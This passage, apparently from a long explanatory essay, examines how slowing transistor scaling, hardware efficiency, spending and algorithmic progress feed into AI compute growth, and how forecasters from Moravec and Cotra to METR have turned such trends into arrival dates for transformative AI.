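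Packages can keep growing for some time. The largest that TSMC makes with its main packaging method has 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC (2026) plans one for 2028 with 14 times that area and room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. The larger package would hold 2.5 times as much silicon after about two years, without any change to the transistor. But ten chips cost roughly ten times as much to make as one, so the transistors in such a package get no cheaper.

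## Why more transistors are not the same as more progress

Even if chipmakers kept adding transistors at the old pace, computers would not automatically become more useful. The transistors have to carry out operations, someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity, and the operations have to produce a better result, such as a more accurate weather forecast or a more capable AI system. Since the mid-2000s, transistor density, speed, energy efficiency, price-performance and useful results have changed at different rates.

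### Operations per second

Programs used to get faster without anyone rewriting them, because each new processor ran at a higher clock frequency. After Dennard scaling failed, higher frequencies would have made chips overheat, so frequencies levelled off. PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* gives the example of an Intel processor from 2020 that ran at 3.6 gigahertz, close to the frequency of a 2012 model. If frequencies had doubled every two years from 2012, the 2020 processor would have run at nearly 60 gigahertz.

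A chart in MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* tracks processor performance on serial and parallel work from 1985 to 2015. Serial work has to run on one processor core because each step needs the result of the step before, while parallel work can be split among many cores. According to BestHub, which summarises the paper behind the chart, clock speeds levelled off after 2005 while parallel performance kept doubling. Manufacturers were using the extra transistors to put more cores on each chip, which does little for serial work.

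Most programs contain some of both. If a share s of the work is serial, n cores speed up the whole program by a factor of

**1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)**

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that must run serially limits how much extra cores can speed it up. If 5 percent of the work is serial, 16 cores make the program about 9 times as fast, 1,000 cores make it just under 20 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. Neural networks are limited much less because they consist mostly of independent multiplications. This helps explain why AI kept benefiting from extra transistors when much other software did not.

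Power limits how many transistors can work at the same time. In 2011, researchers projected that 50 to 80 percent of a chip might have to stay powered off at the 8 nanometre node, depending on its design, its cooling and the task. Designers can fill that part of the chip with specialised circuits that switch on only for the tasks they do well. But such a chip still gains less from doubling its transistors than one that can run them all at once.

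### Operations per joule and per dollar

In 2010, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Efficiency grows 83-fold in a decade at the old rate, but only 14-fold at the new one.

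Individual products can still improve faster than average. The chip designer AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the figures and attributed the gain to better design and optimisation.

Performance per dollar has recently improved faster than energy efficiency. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

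A three-year period that includes one large jump is weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's Blackwell GB300, which shipped in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, which is again a doubling every 1.7 years.

Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in these figures, largely because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin. If Nvidia accepted a lower margin, the price-performance of its chips would rise without any improvement in the chips themselves.

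### One calculation, 60,000 times faster

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, looked for gains that need no new hardware. They rewrote a program for a simple task, multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, several times for the same machine. The task takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The first version, written in Python, took seven hours, while the last took 0.41 seconds.

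| Version of the program | What changes | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Starting point | – | 1 |
| Java | Less translation while the program runs | 11 | 11 |
| C | The computer translates the program in advance | 4.3 | 47 |
| Parallel loops | All cores share the work | 7.8 | 366 |
| Divide and conquer | Blocks of numbers fit into the caches | 18 | 6,727 |
| Vectorisation | One instruction handles several numbers | 3.5 | 23,224 |
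| Hand-picked instructions | The programmer chooses the best vector instructions | 2.7 | 62,806 |

The total gain is almost 16 doublings, which would take 32 years under Moore's Law. The largest step, divide and conquer, cuts the tables into blocks small enough to stay in the caches, so the program spends less time waiting for data, though it does no less arithmetic. Intel (2020) showed these figures in a conference talk to argue that programmers had not "fully exploited what was given to us by Moore".

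The example exaggerates the gains from better software, because few programmers who need a fast matrix multiplication would write it in plain Python. Someone who already had a parallel program in C could still make it 170 times faster. AI developers already use highly tuned code for this operation, and based on Fu's utilisation figures, they could get at most a one-time fivefold gain in training.

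New algorithms can go further because they reduce the number of operations. BestHub reports that for some problems, such as calculating how much can flow through a large network, better algorithms have matched the gains from Moore's Law. But this progress is uneven and eventually slows.

### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

Operations are useful only if they improve a result. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how much results improve with computing power in five fields. For each field, they collected data on performance and the computing power used to achieve it, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope shows how much performance improves with each tenfold increase in computing power.

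| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather | Error in temperature, three days ahead | 0.33 °F less | 0.10 °F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 5 | 87% |
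| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory wells that find oil or gas | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In each case, exponentially more computing brought roughly linear gains because of the nature of the problems. If each side in a chess position has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. Forecasters would like a much more detailed model with boxes one kilometre wide, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing as they had.

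Moore's Law allowed steady progress despite this unfavourable exchange. At the United States weather agency, computing power grew by about half each year, or roughly eight factors of ten between 1972 and 2017. At a third of a degree per factor of ten, the error should have fallen by about 2.7 °F, and it fell by 2.8 °F, from 5.8 to 3.0. If computing had not become cheaper, the agency would have needed a budget a hundred million times larger for the same improvement.

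The percentages in the last column probably overstate the role of hardware. Computing power and algorithms improved over the same decades, so fitting a line to the data can attribute to computing some gains that came from better programs. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal, citing experiments by engineers in these fields. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they ask for a larger computer. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94 percent of the progress.

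The chess evidence shows that this kind of estimate can miss a lot. The line leaves only 12 percent of the variation to factors other than computing power. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed hardware that examined 200 million positions per second.

Two of the other estimates are shaky. For protein folding, the researchers went through around 200 papers but could work out the computing power of only five programs. For oil, they dropped three of the four planned companies because the data were too sparse or implausible. The estimate for the remaining company, BP, also assumes that finding oil with the same computer becomes 14 percentage points harder every year. BP's computing grew by 70 percent a year, enough to add only about 10 points, so its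 success rate should have fallen steadily. The growth in computing and the assumed rise in difficulty are both so steep that their effects are very hard to separate.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. A tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points to a program's Elo rating, which gives it an expected score of 80 percent against its earlier version. Measured by the odds of winning, its strength has quadrupled. A small gain can also be worth a lot of money. An offshore well costs around $650 million, so avoiding one dry well pays for a lot of computing.

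AI broadly fits the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024. But models that do not reason step by step gained only 6 points a year. Developers more than doubled the rate of improvement by teaching models to work through a problem before answering, rather than by getting faster chips.

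Prices show the effect of better methods more directly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the costs of running AI models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. If chips gave 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, they account for between a sixth and a quarter of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Better software, smaller models and competition between sellers must explain the rest. The best results did not get cheaper in the same way, since much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run.

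### How Nvidia got a thousandfold gain from a 2.5-fold better process

AI chips have improved much faster than transistor density. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, compared the company's 2012 K20X processor with the H100. Operations per second rose from about 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion, and broke down both gains.

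| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Larger area of silicon | – | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, and moving the manufacturing process from the 28 nanometre node to the 5 nanometre node accounted for only 1.3 of them.

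Four of the doublings in performance came from using shorter numbers. The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit ones, which are less precise but good enough for most of the work in a neural network. Multiplying numbers a quarter as long takes about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Dally's figures show a similar saving in energy, from 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiplication to 0.2 for an 8-bit one.

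Complex instructions reduce the energy a processor uses for anything other than arithmetic. Before a processor can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. On a graphics processor, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules, twenty times as much as a simple multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction performs a large batch of multiplications at once, which reduces the overhead to 16 percent of the energy used for the arithmetic.

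Skipping zeros, or sparsity, doubles the speed only if developers have first removed half of the connections in the right parts of a network. The comparison is therefore between peak speeds under favourable conditions, and it counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia also has an interest in presenting its designers' work as the main source of progress. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the same thousandfold gain differently. It attributes a factor of 4 to shorter numbers and 100 to chip architecture. Like Dally, it attributes a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process, but it includes higher clock speeds in that figure.

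The manufacturing process may have contributed more than a factor of 2.5, because matrix units are also made of transistors, and a 28 nanometre chip would not have had room for as many of them. Still, Nvidia's chips would have improved far less if the company had kept the 2012 design and only moved it to newer nodes.

According to Dally, energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold from the K20X to the B200, which is a doubling every 1.2 years. If shorter numbers and skipped zeros contributed as much to efficiency as to speed, the gain without them would be about 20-fold, or one doubling every 2.8 years. That is close to the 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues found for graphics processors, and to Koomey's revised trend.

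Some of these sources are running out. Number formats have already been halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. Dally nevertheless expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. His evidence is a small test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times as many as the H100, although TSMC made it on a 5 nanometre process. The chip reached that figure at 0.46 volts, its lowest operating voltage, where transistors switch slowly, and on data in which half the numbers were zero. A commercial chip would probably have to give up part of the gain to run faster.

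### Where fivefold growth a year comes from

The computing used to train AI models can grow because chips get faster or because developers use more chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI estimated each contribution from 63 models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest of their time. The growth can also be divided into higher spending and more computing per dollar. Since 2020, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and computing has risen fivefold, so each dollar has bought about 1.43 times as much computing as the year before.

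Growth factors multiply, so the shares in the table compare their logarithms.

| Division | Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hardware | Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |
| | Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| | Length of the training run | 1.53× | 33% |
| By money | Computing per dollar | 1.43× | 22% |
| | Spending | 3.5× | 78% |

The two divisions describe the same growth, so shares from one cannot be added to shares from the other. Most of the extra spending pays for more chips and longer runs. The three hardware factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than fivefold, because they come from a slightly different sample that covers an earlier period and lacks data for some models.

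**By either calculation, better hardware explains only about a quarter of the growth.** With the separate estimate that chip price-performance improves 49 percent a year, the share is 25 percent. The manufacturing process alone explains about 6 percent of fivefold growth, because a 2.5-fold gain in ten years is only 9.6 percent a year.

The computing power used to train AI models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If developers had spent the same amounts on chips that never became more cost-effective, it would have grown about 1,300-fold. If chip designs had improved but the manufacturing process had not, it would have grown roughly 6,000-fold. Both estimates assume the same spending regardless of hardware, which is too simple because companies might not have raised their budgets so fast if the results had been worse.

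The breakdown shows that AI's recent growth came mainly from larger budgets, so improving chips are not enough reason to expect that pace to continue. The largest increase in training computing took place after growth in transistor density slowed, which undermines the inference that the slowdown will make AI stall. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that memory and advanced packaging, rather than transistors, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025.

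### Money and electricity

Spending cannot keep rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years.

The companies that build most of the data centres were already under financial strain in 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent, so spending was on course to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts' forecasts for AI investment in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the twelve months to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

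A company that runs out of spare cash can keep spending by raising money from outside. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes a general shift towards debt, new shares and leases. But outside investors want a return, and another five years of 70 percent growth would take annual spending past $10 trillion, about a third of US output.

The supply of chips sets another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If the computing power used for a training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles every year. Epoch AI points out that leading AI companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world total because others still use much of it. Once the leading companies hold most of it, they can expand only as fast as factories produce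 more chips.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Running longer than that makes little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and finish sooner. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would need to add chips faster to keep up that growth.

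More computing also takes more electricity. AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months. If energy efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, the electricity needed by a record-setting site doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would be followed within five years by a 100-gigawatt site, which would use more electricity than all AI computing does now.

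Plans for the next sites suggest slower growth. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record will have taken about 11 months to double instead of seven. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build, so companies have already made many of the decisions that will determine their computing capacity in 2028.

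Hardware efficiency becomes much more important when budgets stop growing. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from the observation that the error of a language model falls as a power of its training computing C:

**L = E + K·C^(−κ)**

L measures how badly the model predicts text, E is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and K is a constant. With Lu's value of 0.063 for κ, halving the gap between L and E takes about 60,000 times as much computing (2^(1/0.063)).

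How long that takes depends on what is still growing. The last column of the next table also includes improvements in software, using Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that the computing needed for the same result falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount.

| What still grows | Computing per year | Years to halve the gap | Years with better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance, as since 2020 | 5× | 7 | 4 |
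| Price-performance only, on a fixed budget | 1.49× | 28 | 7 |
| Energy efficiency only, on a fixed supply of electricity | 1.29× | 43 | 8 |

Without software progress, a fixed budget would make the wait four times as long, and any further slowdown in chip improvement would lengthen it proportionally. If software kept improving at its recent rate, the wait would less than double. But developers achieved that rate while the computing available for their experiments was growing rapidly, and that computing would grow far more slowly on a fixed budget.

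## How trends are turned into arrival dates, and how such dates have fared

A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI or a singularity needs a trend to extend and an end point. Moravec and Kurzweil extended the price-performance of computers until it reached the computing power of a brain. Their method leaves out training and the growing budgets behind recent AI. Later forecasters have tried other trends, but each had to assume something about the end point that past data cannot confirm.

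| Method | Trend | End point | Assumption at the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized hardware | Operations per second per dollar | One human brain | Software arrives soon after the hardware |
| Training cost | Computing that a developer can afford | Computing needed to train the AI | The brain shows how much training is enough |
| Hyperbolic fit | World population or output | Infinity | The feedback never weakens |
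| Economic tests | Shares of income, capital and spending | Machines dominate the economy | Past patterns of substitution continue |
| Task length | Time a person needs for tasks that AI can do | A chosen length, such as a year | Test tasks resemble real work |

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) still use the oldest method in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*. They compare Moore's Law with the size of the human brain and conclude that a singularity now seems inevitable. They think transistors have probably reached their limit, but expect quantum computers to take over. The end point is uncertain even by their own figures, since African elephants have 207 billion neurons and people 86 billion, while a bee can navigate, build and communicate with about a million.

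### Computing needed and computing affordable

The most detailed attempt to replace the brain-sized computer with a training budget came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computing needed with 2020 methods as

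**training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α**

F is the amount of computation the model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and K·P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

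Cotra started from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten because 2020 designs seemed less efficient, so F is 10¹⁶. The ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks then suggests about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With α at roughly 0.8, a model of that size needs around 10¹³ examples. If H is one second, multiplying F by the number of examples gives 10²⁹ FLOP. Her full calculation, which uses ranges instead of single values, centres on about ten times as much.

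H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word learns at once whether it was right, whereas one that plans research might have to wait years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into three. She added three other comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives the central estimates:

| Anchor | What it compares training with | FLOP |
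|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Learning with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

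Cotra's six anchors are not direct measurements of biology. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years performs only about 10²⁴ operations, close to what developers had already used for their largest models by 2020. She raised this figure for the lifetime anchor, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the three horizon anchors 65 percent of the weight, the evolution and genome anchors 10 percent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. The last 10 percent covered the possibility that all six were far too low.

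To estimate what developers could afford, she made three more assumptions:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after a millionfold improvement.
- The cost of the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit of between tenfold and 100,000-fold.

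A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these combine. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and ten halvings of the price would raise this to 4 × 10²⁰. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year, one percent of American GDP would be about $500 billion by then, enough to buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed twelve times, making this equivalent to about 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, more than enough for the medium horizon but too little for the long one. The full model, whose ceilings slow growth before 2050, gives a 10 percent chance that training is affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100.

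### How much of the forecast was Moore's Law

Smaller transistors contribute modestly to the price forecast. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra described how computing might become 144 times cheaper in about twenty years. More efficient transistors account for a factor of three, and chips designed for AI for a factor of six. The other factor of eight comes from spreading research costs over longer product lifetimes, lower prices once designs stop changing, and larger production runs. On a logarithmic scale, transistors therefore account for 22 percent of the gain. In this scenario, a slowdown in chip technology helps lower prices, because manufacturers can keep selling the same design for longer.

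But the ceiling strongly affects the later dates. If price-performance stopped improving after that 144-fold gain, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 would drop from 78 to 34 percent. A further sixfold gain would raise it to 52 percent. Cotra acknowledged that hardware prices were probably the least informed part of her model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the related criticism that she spent most of her time on estimates of the computing needed, which span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on what developers could afford.

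Her own alternative assumptions moved the result by decades. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 percent on her conservative assumptions, 18 percent on her best guess and 45 percent on her aggressive assumptions. The median arrival date on the conservative assumptions is 2090.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a weaker milestone. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of the original error to algorithms. Cotra had expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Data up to 2025 showed it growing 10.7-fold a year, with the amount of computing growing 3.6-fold and efficiency about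 threefold.

The largest models of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude below 10³⁵. Closing that gap takes 21.6 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 11.7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Starting from 2020, compute would therefore reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2042 or 2032, assuming no ceiling slows growth.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tests. Later work suggested instead that progress was faster on difficult tasks with more room for improvement. Even without her adjustment, a 16-month halving time means only a 1.68-fold gain a year, against the threefold gain that Alexander uses. Alexander's figure is itself uncertain, since the estimates that Cunningham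 and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

The post-mortem has no actual arrival date to compare with Cotra's forecast of 2050. It judges her date too late because newer forecasts are earlier, and those could be wrong too. However, two of her inputs, spending and the price of computing, were close to what happened in the following five years. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. As a result, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast Alexander describes in 2026.

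Another blogger, nostalgebraist, had called the model little more than a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. Astral Codex Ten answers that this was only one of many background assumptions, and that AI seems on track to arrive before the law breaks down. Both are partly right. More than half of the model's probability for 2100 depends on the hardware ceiling, but the ceiling has little effect on a date ten years away, because larger budgets and better algorithms can provide most of the progress needed by then.

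### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) objected to both the method and the date. His essay is an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988 with Moravec, who expected strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky agreed that people would build it eventually, since the brain proves that it is possible. But he thought forecasters almost never get the timing of a new invention right until it is about two years away.

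Yudkowsky doubted that forecasters could work out how much computing a machine needs from how much the brain uses, because the answer depends on the method. Similarly, a forecaster could not predict when engineers would build an aeroplane from a bird's energy consumption. He expected a new approach to AI to invalidate the calculation, and because many people were looking for one, he also thought the forecast of 2050 was too late.

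Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he used the model to inform his views on timing but did not expect it to pinpoint a year. Yudkowsky had cited "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts tend to place human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's estimate of 2050 fits that pattern exactly, but Karnofsky did not think the resemblance did much to undermine her work.

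Events have partly supported both sides. By 2026 no new approach had made computing a useless measure of progress, which favours Cotra. Alexander identifies the largest break as the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, but he considers it too small to be the change Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates has held up better than his argument against the method, since it required only that existing techniques produce results sooner or that researchers find new ones.

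### Friday, 13 November 2026

Cotra's method needs a threshold, but a hyperbola supplies its own end date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* entitled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted estimates of world population covering about two thousand years with the formula

**N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

where N is the number of people and t the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November, with a stated margin of 5.5 years either way. In the feedback equation for machines improving machines, the exponent of 0.99 corresponds to e = 1.01. The growth rate therefore rises almost in proportion to the population. Their explanation was cooperation, as more people could do more together to overcome the obstacles nature put in their way.

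| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The population growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, soon after the article appeared, then began to fall as families had fewer children. By 2026 it was below 1 percent. But the population itself stayed above the article's curve until the mid-1990s. **For about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating, anyone who looked only at the total would have thought doomsday was ahead of schedule.** The error was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires the rate to pass 2 percent in 1977 and keep climbing, but by then the actual rate was already below 2 percent and falling.

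In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar equation to world economic output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so his model produces a range of possible histories. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman treated this as a sign that long-run growth is less stable than the steady rates of recent decades suggest, and did not take it literally.

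Recent data fit Roodman's curve badly, because output has grown more slowly than the longer history implies. One explanation comes from population history. For most of history, greater output fed more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened once richer parents chose to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can buy more machines to do research however many children people have. Roodman's date therefore depends on whether machines can replace the missing researchers, which cannot be determined by fitting a curve to economic history.

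### Signs of a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked in ordinary economic statistics for evidence that information technology was starting to take over the economy in the way that accelerating growth would require.

Cheap computing can transform total output only if buyers shift towards it as its price falls. Let s be the share of spending that goes to computing, p its price relative to everything else, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. In a standard model,

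**s / (1 − s) is proportional to p^(1 − σ)**

A hundredfold fall in price raises this ratio tenfold if σ is 1.5, but cuts it to a tenth if σ is 0.5. In the second case, people buy more computing but spend less on it overall. Computing then becomes an ever smaller part of the economy however fast it improves, and growth depends on things that are still hard to produce, such as housing and personal care.

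The same reasoning applies to production. If machines can readily replace workers, capital's share of income should rise, the capital stock should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should accelerate. Nordhaus found no such pattern in most of his tests, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's rising share of income and information technology's growing share of the capital stock did point towards a singularity, but both trends moved so slowly that extending them put the crossing roughly a century away.

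Nordhaus's tests are useful because they measure what a singularity would do to the economy, which transistor counts do not. They are better at ruling out an explosion already under way than one that begins later. If AI systems learn to do their own research, the change would first appear inside a few companies, which make up a small part of the national statistics Nordhaus used. Heavy spending on data centres in 2026 should raise information technology's share of the capital stock, but it would do so even if the equipment proved a poor investment.

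### From a day's work to a year's

METR's time horizon, which people often liken to Moore's Law, measures AI ability more directly. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve for each model's chance of success, which in a simple form is

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR put it at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at no less than 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in spring 2026.

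A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16, or seven doublings. The result depends mostly on which stretch of the record a forecaster extends:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate of the trend since 2024 | 1.7 years | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Several later estimates from 2026 | 2.3 years | Mid-2028 |
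| 207 days | Close to the seven months of METR's longer record | 4 years | Early 2030 |

Requiring higher reliability delays these dates. In METR's earlier results, the task length at which a model succeeded 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio holds, reaching 2,000 hours at 80 percent reliability would take another 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the middle pace.

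METR itself considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half lies beyond the available data. The estimate then depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and a few more successes or failures can move it by many hours. Even within the range of the tasks, METR lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent in March 2026 after changing its statistical assumptions.

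A model that could complete a year-long task would not by itself amount to a singularity. At the 50 percent horizon, it would fail about half its attempts. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that a computer can usually check, whereas a year of real work involves changing instructions, other people and problems that nobody wrote down. The horizon measures how long a task the model can handle, not how fast research progresses. A horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially, with no special point at 2,000 hours, or a working year.

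Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that serious self-improvement would require a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

All these methods assume that a past trend will continue for some time. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested that assumption in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected historical prices or costs for 53 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and solar panels. For each past year, they fitted a trend to the preceding few years, extended it, and compared the result with the actual figures that followed.

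They treated the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by the same average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is

**error = v·√(τ + τ²/m)**

where v is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m how many years of data went into the trend. The τ comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the slope, and it overtakes the first term when the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back. In the real data, a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next, which makes errors somewhat larger.

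For solar panels v was about 0.15, which with 20 years of data gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5 after five years and 2.6 after 20 years. With only five years of data, the typical error after 20 years is a factor of 4.5. This matters for METR's 89-day doubling time because it rested on about two years of results, so a forecast for 2029 already extends further ahead than the data go back.

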